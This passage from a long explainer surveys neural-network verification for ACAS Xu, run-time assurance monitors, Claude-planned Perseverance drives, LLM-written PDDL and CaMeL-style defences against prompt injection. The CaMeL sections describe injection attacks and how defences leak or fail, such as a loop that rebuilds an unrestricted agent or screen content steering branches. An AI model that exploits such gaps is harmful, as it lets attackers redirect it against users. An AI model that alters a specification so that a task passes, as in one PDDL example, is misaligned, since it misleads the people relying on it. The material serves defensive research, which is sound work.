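*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem on a later prototype, which used 45 small networks to give faster answers. Each network handled one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft would reach similar heights. That left five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network had 300 units in its inner layers, and all 45 took up less than three megabytes in total.

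One of the properties they checked says that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The advisory with the lowest score wins, so in symbols the property is:

If 1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*<sub>own</sub> ≥ 980 and *v*<sub>int</sub> ≥ 960, then *y*<sub>clear</sub> > min(*y*<sub>weak left</sub>, *y*<sub>weak right</sub>, *y*<sub>strong left</sub>, *y*<sub>strong right</sub>).

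Here *ρ* is the distance to the intruder in feet, *θ* is the intruder's direction and *ψ* is its heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading. The speeds are in feet per second, and each *y* is a score.

Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the property. Each unit is "on" if its total is positive and "off" otherwise. If every unit's state were known, the network would be a set of linear equations, and a standard method called simplex could determine whether such an input exists. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex therefore starts without deciding the states and temporarily lets some units have inconsistent values. It repairs these units one at a time, and considers "on" and "off" separately for a unit only after repairing it several times. Each such decision narrows the possible values of other units. Deciding about a tenth of the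 units was often enough to settle the rest.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held in all | 8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Held in 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Held in 1, failed in 35 | 23 hours |
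| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |

One failure was a real fault. After a "weak left" advisory, one network could give advice that disagreed with the table. Simulations had also shown this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of another property were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so "clear" can score badly even when the intruder is far away. In that case the specification was wrong, which is a validation problem.

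These properties cover small parts of the networks' task. The one written out above applies only to fast aircraft at distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. None of them establishes that following the advice will prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with Jeannin's safe regions to show that it will.

### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Checks that took days in 2017 now take less than two minutes. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within a limit of 116 seconds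 per question, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, was built mostly by an AI coding agent, Claude Code, over two months and came second overall.

The leading tools calculate upper and lower bounds on each unit's value for a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the region into smaller ones, or treats a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately, and recalculates the bounds. Graphics processors can work on many of these pieces in parallel.

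Larger networks are still difficult to verify. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the questions about it involved changing only a single pixel. The best tool answered 63 per cent of a set of deliberately hard questions about smaller image classifiers. The competition's vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. The questions are also local, such as whether a slightly altered picture gets the same label. ACAS Xu is well suited to verification because its five inputs have physical meanings, so engineers can specify a useful region of inputs and what the network should output there.

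Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. The organisers want to eventually require a proof with every "holds" verdict, so that a separate program can check it.

### Rounding errors

Most of these tools model the network using exact real-number arithmetic, while the computer on the aircraft uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in the first step. An error of this kind can reverse the order of two advisories with almost equal scores, and the real network can then break a property proved for its ideal version. Jia and Rinard demonstrated such a violation in 2020 by finding inputs that changed a network's answer after a verifier had ruled such inputs out.

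The verifier may make rounding errors of its own. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor and was one of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu question. Engineers can also prove a stronger property than they need. If "clear of conflict" loses by at least 0.01 and rounding can change the scores by at most 0.001, the result still holds on the aircraft. Katz and colleagues suggested repeating the final steps in exact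 arithmetic or producing a proof that another program can check.

Part of the problem is that the same network can give slightly different results on different machines. The competition deals with this by running every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues point out that this makes borderline results repeatable but doesn't settle which result is right. Repeatability is still useful for an aircraft, because the manufacturer can fix the software and the processor and verify that exact combination. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a proof with no margin, but not to give up on verifying networks this small.

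### Run-time assurance: leaving the controller free

Jeannin and colleagues also suggested using their safe regions in flight, where a small program could test each advisory and replace any that failed. Within the model's assumptions, the guarantee would then hold whatever the table contained, and would hold equally well for a neural network.

This is an example of run-time assurance, in which a checked monitor overrides an unchecked controller that is about to leave its operating envelope. A well-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. (It is unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex.) A complex controller normally runs the system. If the system nears a state from which a simple, verified backup controller could not recover, a switch hands control to the backup.

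The standards body ASTM International described this design for unmanned aircraft in its 2017 standard F3269 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. Under F3269, developers can use a function that is too complex to verify by the usual methods if a monitor and a recovery function keep the aircraft within safe limits. The monitor and recovery function then need the rigorous checking, for example under DO-178C.

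The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started an emergency recovery now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. By the early 2020s it had saved at least ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness during hard turns. Here the unchecked controller is a person, but the monitor would work the same way with a neural network in control.

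A jet descending at 300 feet per second that pulls up with a net acceleration of four times gravity loses about 350 feet before it stops descending. If it needs a second to roll level first, it loses another 300 feet, so a monitor that intervenes at 600 feet is too late. A monitor that intervenes at 3,000 feet would keep interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose. The Air Force wanted pilots to leave the system switched on, so the system intervenes at almost the last moment.

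Run-time assurance also depends on a fallback known to be safe. Pulling up is nearly always a good way to avoid the ground, but no single manoeuvre works as well for avoiding another aircraft. In the 2016 comparison, Jeannin and colleagues found between 10 and 14 billion points at which no advisory passed their tests. A monitor that waited until the aircraft reached one of those points would have no safe advisory to issue.

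A monitor that is too strict intervenes unnecessarily. One that used the original test would overrule the table at about 15 billion points, often when ACAS X was going to correct itself anyway. The later test would cause far fewer interruptions, but it relies on the pilot also following the next advisory in time. Every monitor is also limited by the information it has. The F-16 system, for example, can't avoid a hill that is missing from its map.

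### How regulators treat learned components

Aviation authorities are starting with learned components that resemble the ACAS Xu networks. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people and AI that works with them, and covers both supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

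EASA is basing the work on its existing machine learning guidance, under which developers are asked to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate and show that their training and test data cover them. For the ACAS Xu networks, those conditions could include distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, the widest ranges that Katz and colleagues checked. Operating conditions are harder to define for most components. For example, a camera used to detect runways has to work despite rain, glare and worn paint, and nobody can list every possible image. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers little guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its neural networks.

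Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and objects to "black box" systems whose decisions people can't understand or trace. The association adds that calling a system AI is no reason to accept less control over it.

EASA's guidance applies to models that developers train beforehand and freeze at the time of approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA plans to deal with learned AI first. A proof about a network applies only to the weights that the verifier examined, so it would soon stop applying to a network that kept learning in flight. If developers retrain a frozen network on the ground, they have to repeat the checks. The best tools of 2026 could repeat them for the 45 ACAS Xu networks in at most six hours.

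## Mars drives planned by Claude: a general model writing in a restricted language

Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, is far larger than the neural networks in ACAS Xu, which do one small job. It can do many tasks, from drafting emails to writing software, and no existing tool can prove how such a model will behave. JPL still let Claude plan two drives for the Perseverance rover, on 8 and 10 December 2025, because engineers could check each route before sending it. The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second.

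Human drivers, rather than the onboard planner, choose the rover's route. They can't steer the rover directly because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so they send a series of waypoints, fixed points where the rover starts following new instructions, and find out later how the drive went. A bad route can end a mission. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never drove again.

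### From orbital images to rover commands

Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* describes Claude's work more fully. JPL's engineers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read files and write programs, and gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then studied orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. According to JPL, it identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous path between them.

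Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the result as commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that covered more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made some changes before sending it to Mars.

The published accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL writes that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". But Anthropic reports that rover drivers changed the route after reviewing it, and NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* says that human drivers planned the start of the 10 December drive, using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. JPL's phrase can only be accurate for Claude's draft, and even the draft drew on the drivers' past experience.

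JPL also says that Claude used the same images and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level images that human planners use. Anthropic's account is more plausible because it explains a specific correction the drivers made.

It is also unclear how closely the final waypoints matched Claude's segments. A 246-metre drive would contain about 25 ten-metre segments, but JPL describes a map of that drive with only seven waypoints. Claude or the engineers may have merged some segments.

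### What the language made checkable

Rover Markup Language is based on XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with a tag. An invented fragment in a similar style might look like this:

```xml
<drive>
  <waypoint x="10.0" y="0.5"/>
  <waypoint x="19.8" y="2.4"/>
</drive>
```

A program can reject this file if a tag is unknown or a coordinate is missing. It can also calculate that the two points are ten metres apart, look up the slope between them and simulate the rover driving from one to the other. None of these checks requires knowing why Claude chose those points. If Claude had instead written a program that picked waypoints during the drive, the engineers would have had to consider every route that program might pick.

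The restriction applied only to what Claude handed over. Inside Claude Code, Claude could reason freely and write any program. JPL could replace Claude with a newer model and keep the same check, and the same is true of the unverified optimiser in Mussot and colleagues' satellite proposal.

JPL's check was weaker than the French verifier because it relied on simulation and expert judgement. Some newer AI agents, by contrast, must prove that a plan obeys written policies before they run it. The figure of 500,000 variables refers to how much detail the simulation tracked, not how many routes or types of terrain it tried, because a simulated drive follows only one path through the state space.

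JPL and Anthropic also describe the purpose of the simulation differently. JPL says it ensured that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, which is a form of verification. Anthropic says it also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The accuracy of those hazard predictions depends on how well the simulation's map describes the ground.

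### Protection on board

The rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, chose the path to each of Claude's waypoints. AutoNav photographs the ground as the rover moves and uses the images to build a three-dimensional map of hazards, from which it plans a path. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation of the 10 December drive, shows the rover comparing different paths from moment to moment. AutoNav could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones", areas marked on the map beforehand that formed a physical operating envelope.

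The protection depends on the rover's driving mode. *Roving on the Edge* (2026), a paper by Maimone and colleagues at JPL on the rover's climb out of Jezero Crater, describes the modes. In the standard mode, used for about three-quarters of the distance driven, the rover avoids both the obstacles its cameras detect and any areas that human planners have ruled out. In "unguarded" mode, used for another 23 per cent, it follows the path sent from Earth and ignores its images of the terrain. A review of AI-written commands therefore has to cover the driving mode as well as the waypoints.

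Even the standard mode mainly protects against hazards with a visible shape, such as rocks. Loose sand is harder to recognise. In autumn 2024 the rover began climbing a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. The human team had expected a simple climb because the slope was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. Maimone and colleagues report that the wheels got very little grip and that many drives ended early. The rover compares successive images to measure how far it has moved, so it can stop when its wheels slip too much. This limits the damage from a bad route, but only after the rover has driven into the sand.

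### The correction at the sand ripples

The rover drivers corrected Claude's route where it ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital ones, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Anthropic describes this as one of a few minor changes.

Claude missed the detail because it was working from images taken from orbit. For comparison, an orbital map that JPL sent to the rover that same month had pixels 50 centimetres across, according to Maimone and colleagues, and a small ripple would be little more than a smudge at that resolution. Claude's images may have been sharper.

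Claude's review of its own work could not have fixed this, since the review used the same pictures as the draft. The drivers improved the route because they had information Claude lacked. Giving Claude the ground-level images would be an obvious next step and would probably produce better routes, but it would also leave the reviewers with less independent information to check those routes against.

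Nobody knows what would have happened without the correction. Claude's original segments might have worked perfectly well, particularly with AutoNav running.

### How much two drives can show

The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a usable route in an existing command language. On 10 December the rover's path closely matched the planned one, so AutoNav had little need to depart from it. But the two drives covered only about 1 per cent of the distance Perseverance had driven by then. If every drive had the same independent chance of failing, two successes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that this chance was below 78 per cent.

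JPL has much better statistics for other parts of the rover's driving. The method of measuring movement from images had worked 99.83 per cent of the time by December 2025, but Maimone and colleagues report that 42 per cent of its failures happened on a single 75-metre stretch where the ground was too featureless to track. A model that plans good routes over familiar terrain could have similar weak spots, and finding them would take many more drives or a large set of simulated ones.

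JPL also had time to check these routes on Earth, while a system planning its own route on board might not. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that the engineers expect using Claude this way to halve route-planning time. This is a forecast, and any calculation of the saving also has to include the time people spend on review.

The practice doesn't seem to have become routine. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), published ten months after the demonstration, says rover planners on Earth select the waypoints.

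### Language models that write planning problems

Claude wrote the route itself. Another approach is to have a language model describe the problem and let a conventional planner solve it. The usual language for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes actions by their preconditions and effects, much like the planning language that Bylander studied. One file defines the available actions, and another lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Here is a simplified problem, in which a truck has to deliver a parcel:

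```
objects:  parcel, truck, depot, shop
start:    parcel at depot, truck at depot, road from depot to shop
goal:     parcel at shop
```

If the model leaves out the road, the file is still well formed, but the planner can't find a plan. This is a safe failure, because somebody will notice it. If the model writes "truck at shop" as the goal, the planner finds a valid plan that leaves the parcel at the depot. Any plan from a sound planner solves the problem in the file, but the planner can't check whether that is the problem the user meant.

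Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, measured how well four fairly small open models write such files. They used 1,000 test problems, all known to be solvable, from 13 planning domains, including logistics and rover missions. They first tested the models as they were, then trained them on correct examples and let them revise a failed file up to five times, using error messages from the planner and from a program that checks the file's form. The table gives the results before and after these changes.

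| Model | Well formed | Solved, among the well formed | Overlap with the intended facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% → 85% | 10% → 81% | 53% → 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% → 83% | 25% → 79% | 62% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 85% → 90% | 32% → 58% | 34% → 57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 70% → 79% | 38% → 38% | 40% → 32% |

Before training, the models usually got the form right but rarely produced a problem that the planner could solve. Multiplying the first two columns shows that only 7 to 27 per cent of their files were both well formed and solvable. Checking the form alone would have let most of the bad files through. Training greatly improved three models and made the fourth worse, although revision recovered most of that loss.

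The untrained baseline's success rate fell from about 13 to 9 per cent as problems grew from 10 to 40 objects. With planner feedback, the rate was only about 42 per cent at 40 objects.

A second comparison shows the benefit of handing the search to a planner. The trained Llama model, paired with a planner, solved 78 per cent of a set of logistics problems. The much larger GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 solved 42 and 56 per cent when they wrote the list of actions themselves. The comparison favours the Llama model, which had trained on problems of the same kind. Jiang and colleagues did not test how well the larger models write PDDL, so the results give little evidence of what the best current models could do.

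It is harder to tell how often a model describes the wrong problem. The last column gives the facts that the two files share as a proportion of all the facts in either. If the correct file has ten facts and the model gets nine right and one wrong, the overlap is 9 out of 11, or 82 per cent. The wrong fact might be a harmless detail or the goal itself, and the average also includes badly formed files, so it can't be converted into a rate of wrong problems.

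Jiang and colleagues also compared the resulting plans with reference plans, but most of their agreement rates are slightly higher than the share of problems solved. This shouldn't be possible under their definitions when every reference problem has a solution, so the rates are not a reliable substitute.

The test was also easier than ordinary use in one respect. A program generated each description from the correct PDDL file, so the text stated every object and fact in a regular form. People who write their own requests leave things out and use ambiguous words.

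Planner feedback doesn't remove the risk of solving the wrong problem, because revision stops once the planner finds a plan. In the delivery example, an error message might lead the model to add the missing road. That repair is correct if the user's description mentioned a road. If there is no road, adding one makes the problem solvable but the description false, and the planner will still accept it.

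## CaMeL: agents that must write their program before reading untrusted data

JPL's engineers could check Claude's route because Claude finished writing it before the rover moved. Most AI agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so they never produce a complete plan to check.

An ordinary agent runs in a loop. A program sends a language model the user's request and a list of tools, such as "search email" or "send money". The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments. The program calls the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) models each reply as a random draw whose probabilities depend on every earlier message.

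The loop makes agents flexible. An agent that can't find a file in one folder can look in another, even if nobody planned for that. For the same reason, nobody can list in advance what it might do. With ten tools, there are 10 billion possible sequences of ten calls, not counting the arguments, which can be almost any text. The agent's next step also depends on what it has just read, including emails and web pages written by strangers. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in the data the agent reads to make it follow their instructions.

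Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection attacks or use a second model to detect them. The programmer Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that these defences aren't enough, because attackers can keep trying until they find an attack that a 99 per cent reliable detector misses. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead limits what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text.

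### A program written in advance

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed dividing an agent between two language models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that runs the agent's code and keeps track of its data. It works like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program. It doesn't see the contents of any email, file or web page.
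2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls in it.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a reading model, which can't call tools. The reading model returns a value of a stated type, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores it in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags.
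5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that looks at the arguments and their tags and either allows or denies the call.

The planning model writes in a restricted version of Python, a language that models can already use well. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, note that this version excludes arbitrary "while" loops, a restriction similar to Holzmann's rule for loops in C.

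Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. In outline, the planning model might write:

```
notes    = find_file("notes from last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
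document = find_file(title)
send_email(to = address, attach = document)
```

The planning model doesn't know the address or the title when it writes this. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted, and the address and title inherit that tag. The document also carries a list of the people who may read it. Suppose the policy for sending email is that the recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message. The result then depends on what the notes contain:

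| Address in the notes | Document named in the notes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's | The right one, already shared with Bob | The agent sends it |
| A stranger's | The right one | The interpreter blocks the email |
| Bob's | The right one, not yet shared with Bob | The interpreter blocks the email |
| Bob's | The wrong one, already shared with Bob | The agent sends the wrong document |

Willison's original design would have allowed the email to the stranger, because it had no tags or policies. CaMeL's policy also blocks a legitimate request when Bob doesn't yet have access to the document, which may be why the user wants to send it. The interpreter can ask the user to approve the email instead of refusing.

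Dividing the work can also protect the user's privacy. A smaller model on the user's computer can read the user's files, so the company that runs the planning model never sees them.

### What the design guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. In the example, the program contains no calls that delete a file or send a second email, so nothing in the notes can make the agent do either, even if the notes completely mislead the reading model.

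CaMeL also applies its policies to every call, but this protects the user only if the policies are good and the tags are correct. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do this.

Control-flow integrity leaves several things unchecked. The reading model may extract the wrong address or write a false summary. If a program contains "if the email is urgent, forward it to my manager", the sender can influence whether the agent forwards it. The planning model may also misinterpret the request and write the wrong program. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes a stranger's text into it, the planning model processes that text as part of its instructions.

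The tags can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that when the interpreter inserted an untrusted value into fixed text, it could treat the result as trusted. They also found that branches can leak secrets. Suppose a program changes a variable only when a secret balance is low. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is high, but the interpreter adds the "secret" tag only when it runs the line that changes the variable. A program that makes the choice in two steps can therefore end up with an untagged variable that reveals the secret.

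CaMeL's error handling is another weakness. If a program fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter prompts the planning model for a new one and includes the error message. CaMeL censors these messages to keep out untrusted text, but without a formal guarantee. Each failure can also reveal one bit of secret information, such as whether a policy blocked the program, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

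Researchers can fix particular faults like these, but CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small language, LLMbda, and proved such a theorem for it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In LLMbda, secret data can't affect public results, except by changing whether the program finishes. This guarantee depends on people labelling the data correctly and putting checks on the right tools.

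### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually judge how much such a design limits an agent by measuring the agent's utility, the share of legitimate benchmark tasks it completes. The standard benchmark is *AgentDojo*, which has 97 tasks, such as managing email, banking and booking travel, and 629 security test cases. The U.S. AI Safety Institute has its own extended version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

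*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL and reported that it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Later tests found a larger drop in task completion, especially with strict policies.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models:

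| Model | Completed with policies off | Completed with policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |

Sixteen tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely, but TypeGuard, a system that enforces comparable policies in a different programming language, had a similar drop. It completed 15 of 21 tasks involving the messaging service Slack without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

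In the banking runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with CaMeL's policies off and none of 588 with them on. Most of the protection therefore came from writing the program in advance. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the program didn't need the calls that the attack depended on. The policies stopped only a handful of attacks and removed nearly half the completed tasks, which looks like a poor trade on these figures. However, the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who could guess the agent's program might succeed more often against an agent without policies.

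*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even lower result from a run on the whole benchmark, in which CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and blocked all 629 attacks. This may understate what CaMeL can do, because the paper presents a rival defence, which completed 59 tasks, and its researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the comparison.

Asking the user to approve blocked calls would recover some of the lost tasks. But people who see too many requests may start approving them all without reading, which would defeat the policies. The interpreter's checks can also stop a task halfway, as EO-1's checks could. Newer systems, including CaMeLoT, check the whole program before it starts.

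### Tasks that say "do what this file says"

CaMeL has the most trouble when the user wants the agent to take instructions from a file. If the request is "pay the bill in this file", the planning model can write a program that reads the account number and amount and makes one payment. But the account number comes from an untrusted file, so a strict policy blocks the payment. If the request is "follow the instructions in this file", the planning model can't even choose which tools the program will use, because that depends on instructions it hasn't read.

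In Garby and colleagues' tests, a planning model got around this by writing a loop that went through the file's instructions, with a branch for each tool, which in effect rebuilt an ordinary agent inside CaMeL. Control-flow integrity still technically held, because every call was in the program, but the program could follow almost any instruction in the file. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off. The guarantee therefore gives less protection when the program allows a wider range of actions.

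Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, offers a partial solution. Its programs can "endorse" an untrusted value, explicitly marking it as trusted. The planning model has to write every endorsement before it sees any outside data, so a reviewer can find them all in the program. With its checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Removing endorsement lowered Randori's score from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

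Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Both versions of the file come from the same place, so a rule based on where data came from has to allow both payments or block both. Debenedetti and colleagues treat this case as outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

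The loss is partly intentional. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs of this kind, which constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

### Using a computer without seeing the screen

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because its tools have clear meanings and return data in predictable forms. An agent that operates an ordinary computer has to click and type on screens that can look different every time. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting, where the planning model has to prepare for screens it will never see.

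Their version, CaMeL-NOVA, asks the planning model to write each step in three parts. The program first has a reading model describe the screen, then checks the description against a prediction such as "the login page is open", and acts only after that. If the prediction is wrong, the program takes a different branch, which the planning model also had to write in advance. The average program is much longer as a result:

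| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic version | Computer use, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of a typical program consists of fallbacks that don't run but are still necessary. Of 60 tasks, the basic version completed 11 within three attempts, while CaMeL-NOVA completed 35.

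Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of a leading model. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with CaMeL-NOVA on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary programs such as web browsers and spreadsheets. These appear to be the tasks that Claude had completed without protection. With CaMeL-NOVA, it completed 62 of them, or 57 per cent, in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28 per cent, on the first attempt.

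A user who gets five attempts still has to work out which one succeeded, and each attempt may change files or send messages. Foerster and colleagues also put the unprotected Claude at a disadvantage by limiting it to 15 steps per task. It scored 38 per cent under that limit, but its published score with 50 steps is 58 per cent. CaMeL-NOVA would probably have retained a smaller share of Claude's full performance.

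The paper also reports a 19 per cent improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS. That figure compares three attempts under CaMeL-NOVA with what appears to be a single unprotected attempt. With one attempt each, the protected version completed 51 of 339 automatically scored tasks, while the unprotected one seems to have completed 60. In the protected version, a much larger model could write the program. Foerster and colleagues found that which model planned mattered more than which model operated the screen, so better planners should reduce the performance lost to the protection.

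CaMeL-NOVA also guarantees less than the original. "Send email" always does the same thing, but a click at certain coordinates may open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The tool and its arguments therefore reveal little about what a click will do, and Foerster and colleagues left out policies based on them. An attacker still can't add a new action to the program, but misleading content on the screen can steer it into the wrong branch. A program with 40 branches offers many more chances for this than a typical AgentDojo program. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing several sources of information about the screen, but their test attacks got past these checks too.

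### When agents give each other instructions

In some systems, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a job among several others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent uses CaMeL.

Suppose an orchestrator directs one agent that searches a database and another that sends messages. The orchestrator puts text from the database into its instructions for the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model receives the database text as part of a trusted request. Control-flow integrity has then failed for the system as a whole, even though the orchestrator's own planning model never received that text.

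Multi-CaMeL gives each agent an instruction, which the planning model reads, and a separate set of variables, which it doesn't. For example, the orchestrator can write "send this summary to Julie" as the instruction and put the summary in a variable. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and a variable keeps its tags when it passes to another agent.

Multi-CaMeL, like the original CaMeL, needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. An ordinary agent can call a tool and look at the result, but a CaMeL program has to include the code that handles the result before anyone has seen it. The description therefore has to specify, for example, whether a search returns a list of names or a link to a file. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. It would be harder for an agent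 that has to use unfamiliar tools as it finds them.

They tested security on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Strong models may still need CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, but a result of 0 out of 949 is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.4 per cent, and the test covered only the benchmark's own attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

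The evaluation used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. Using CaMeL for each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. None of these tests used policies, so they measure only the effect of writing programs in advance and keeping instructions separate from data.

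Most of the failures happened because a tool's result showed that the agent needed to take a step its program didn't include. In other cases, the orchestrator asked another agent for data about one machine or period, and that agent couldn't find it and returned data about a similar one. The orchestrator's program had no branch for this, so it continued with the wrong data.

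## SPA, Soteria and CaMeLoT: agent plans checked before they run

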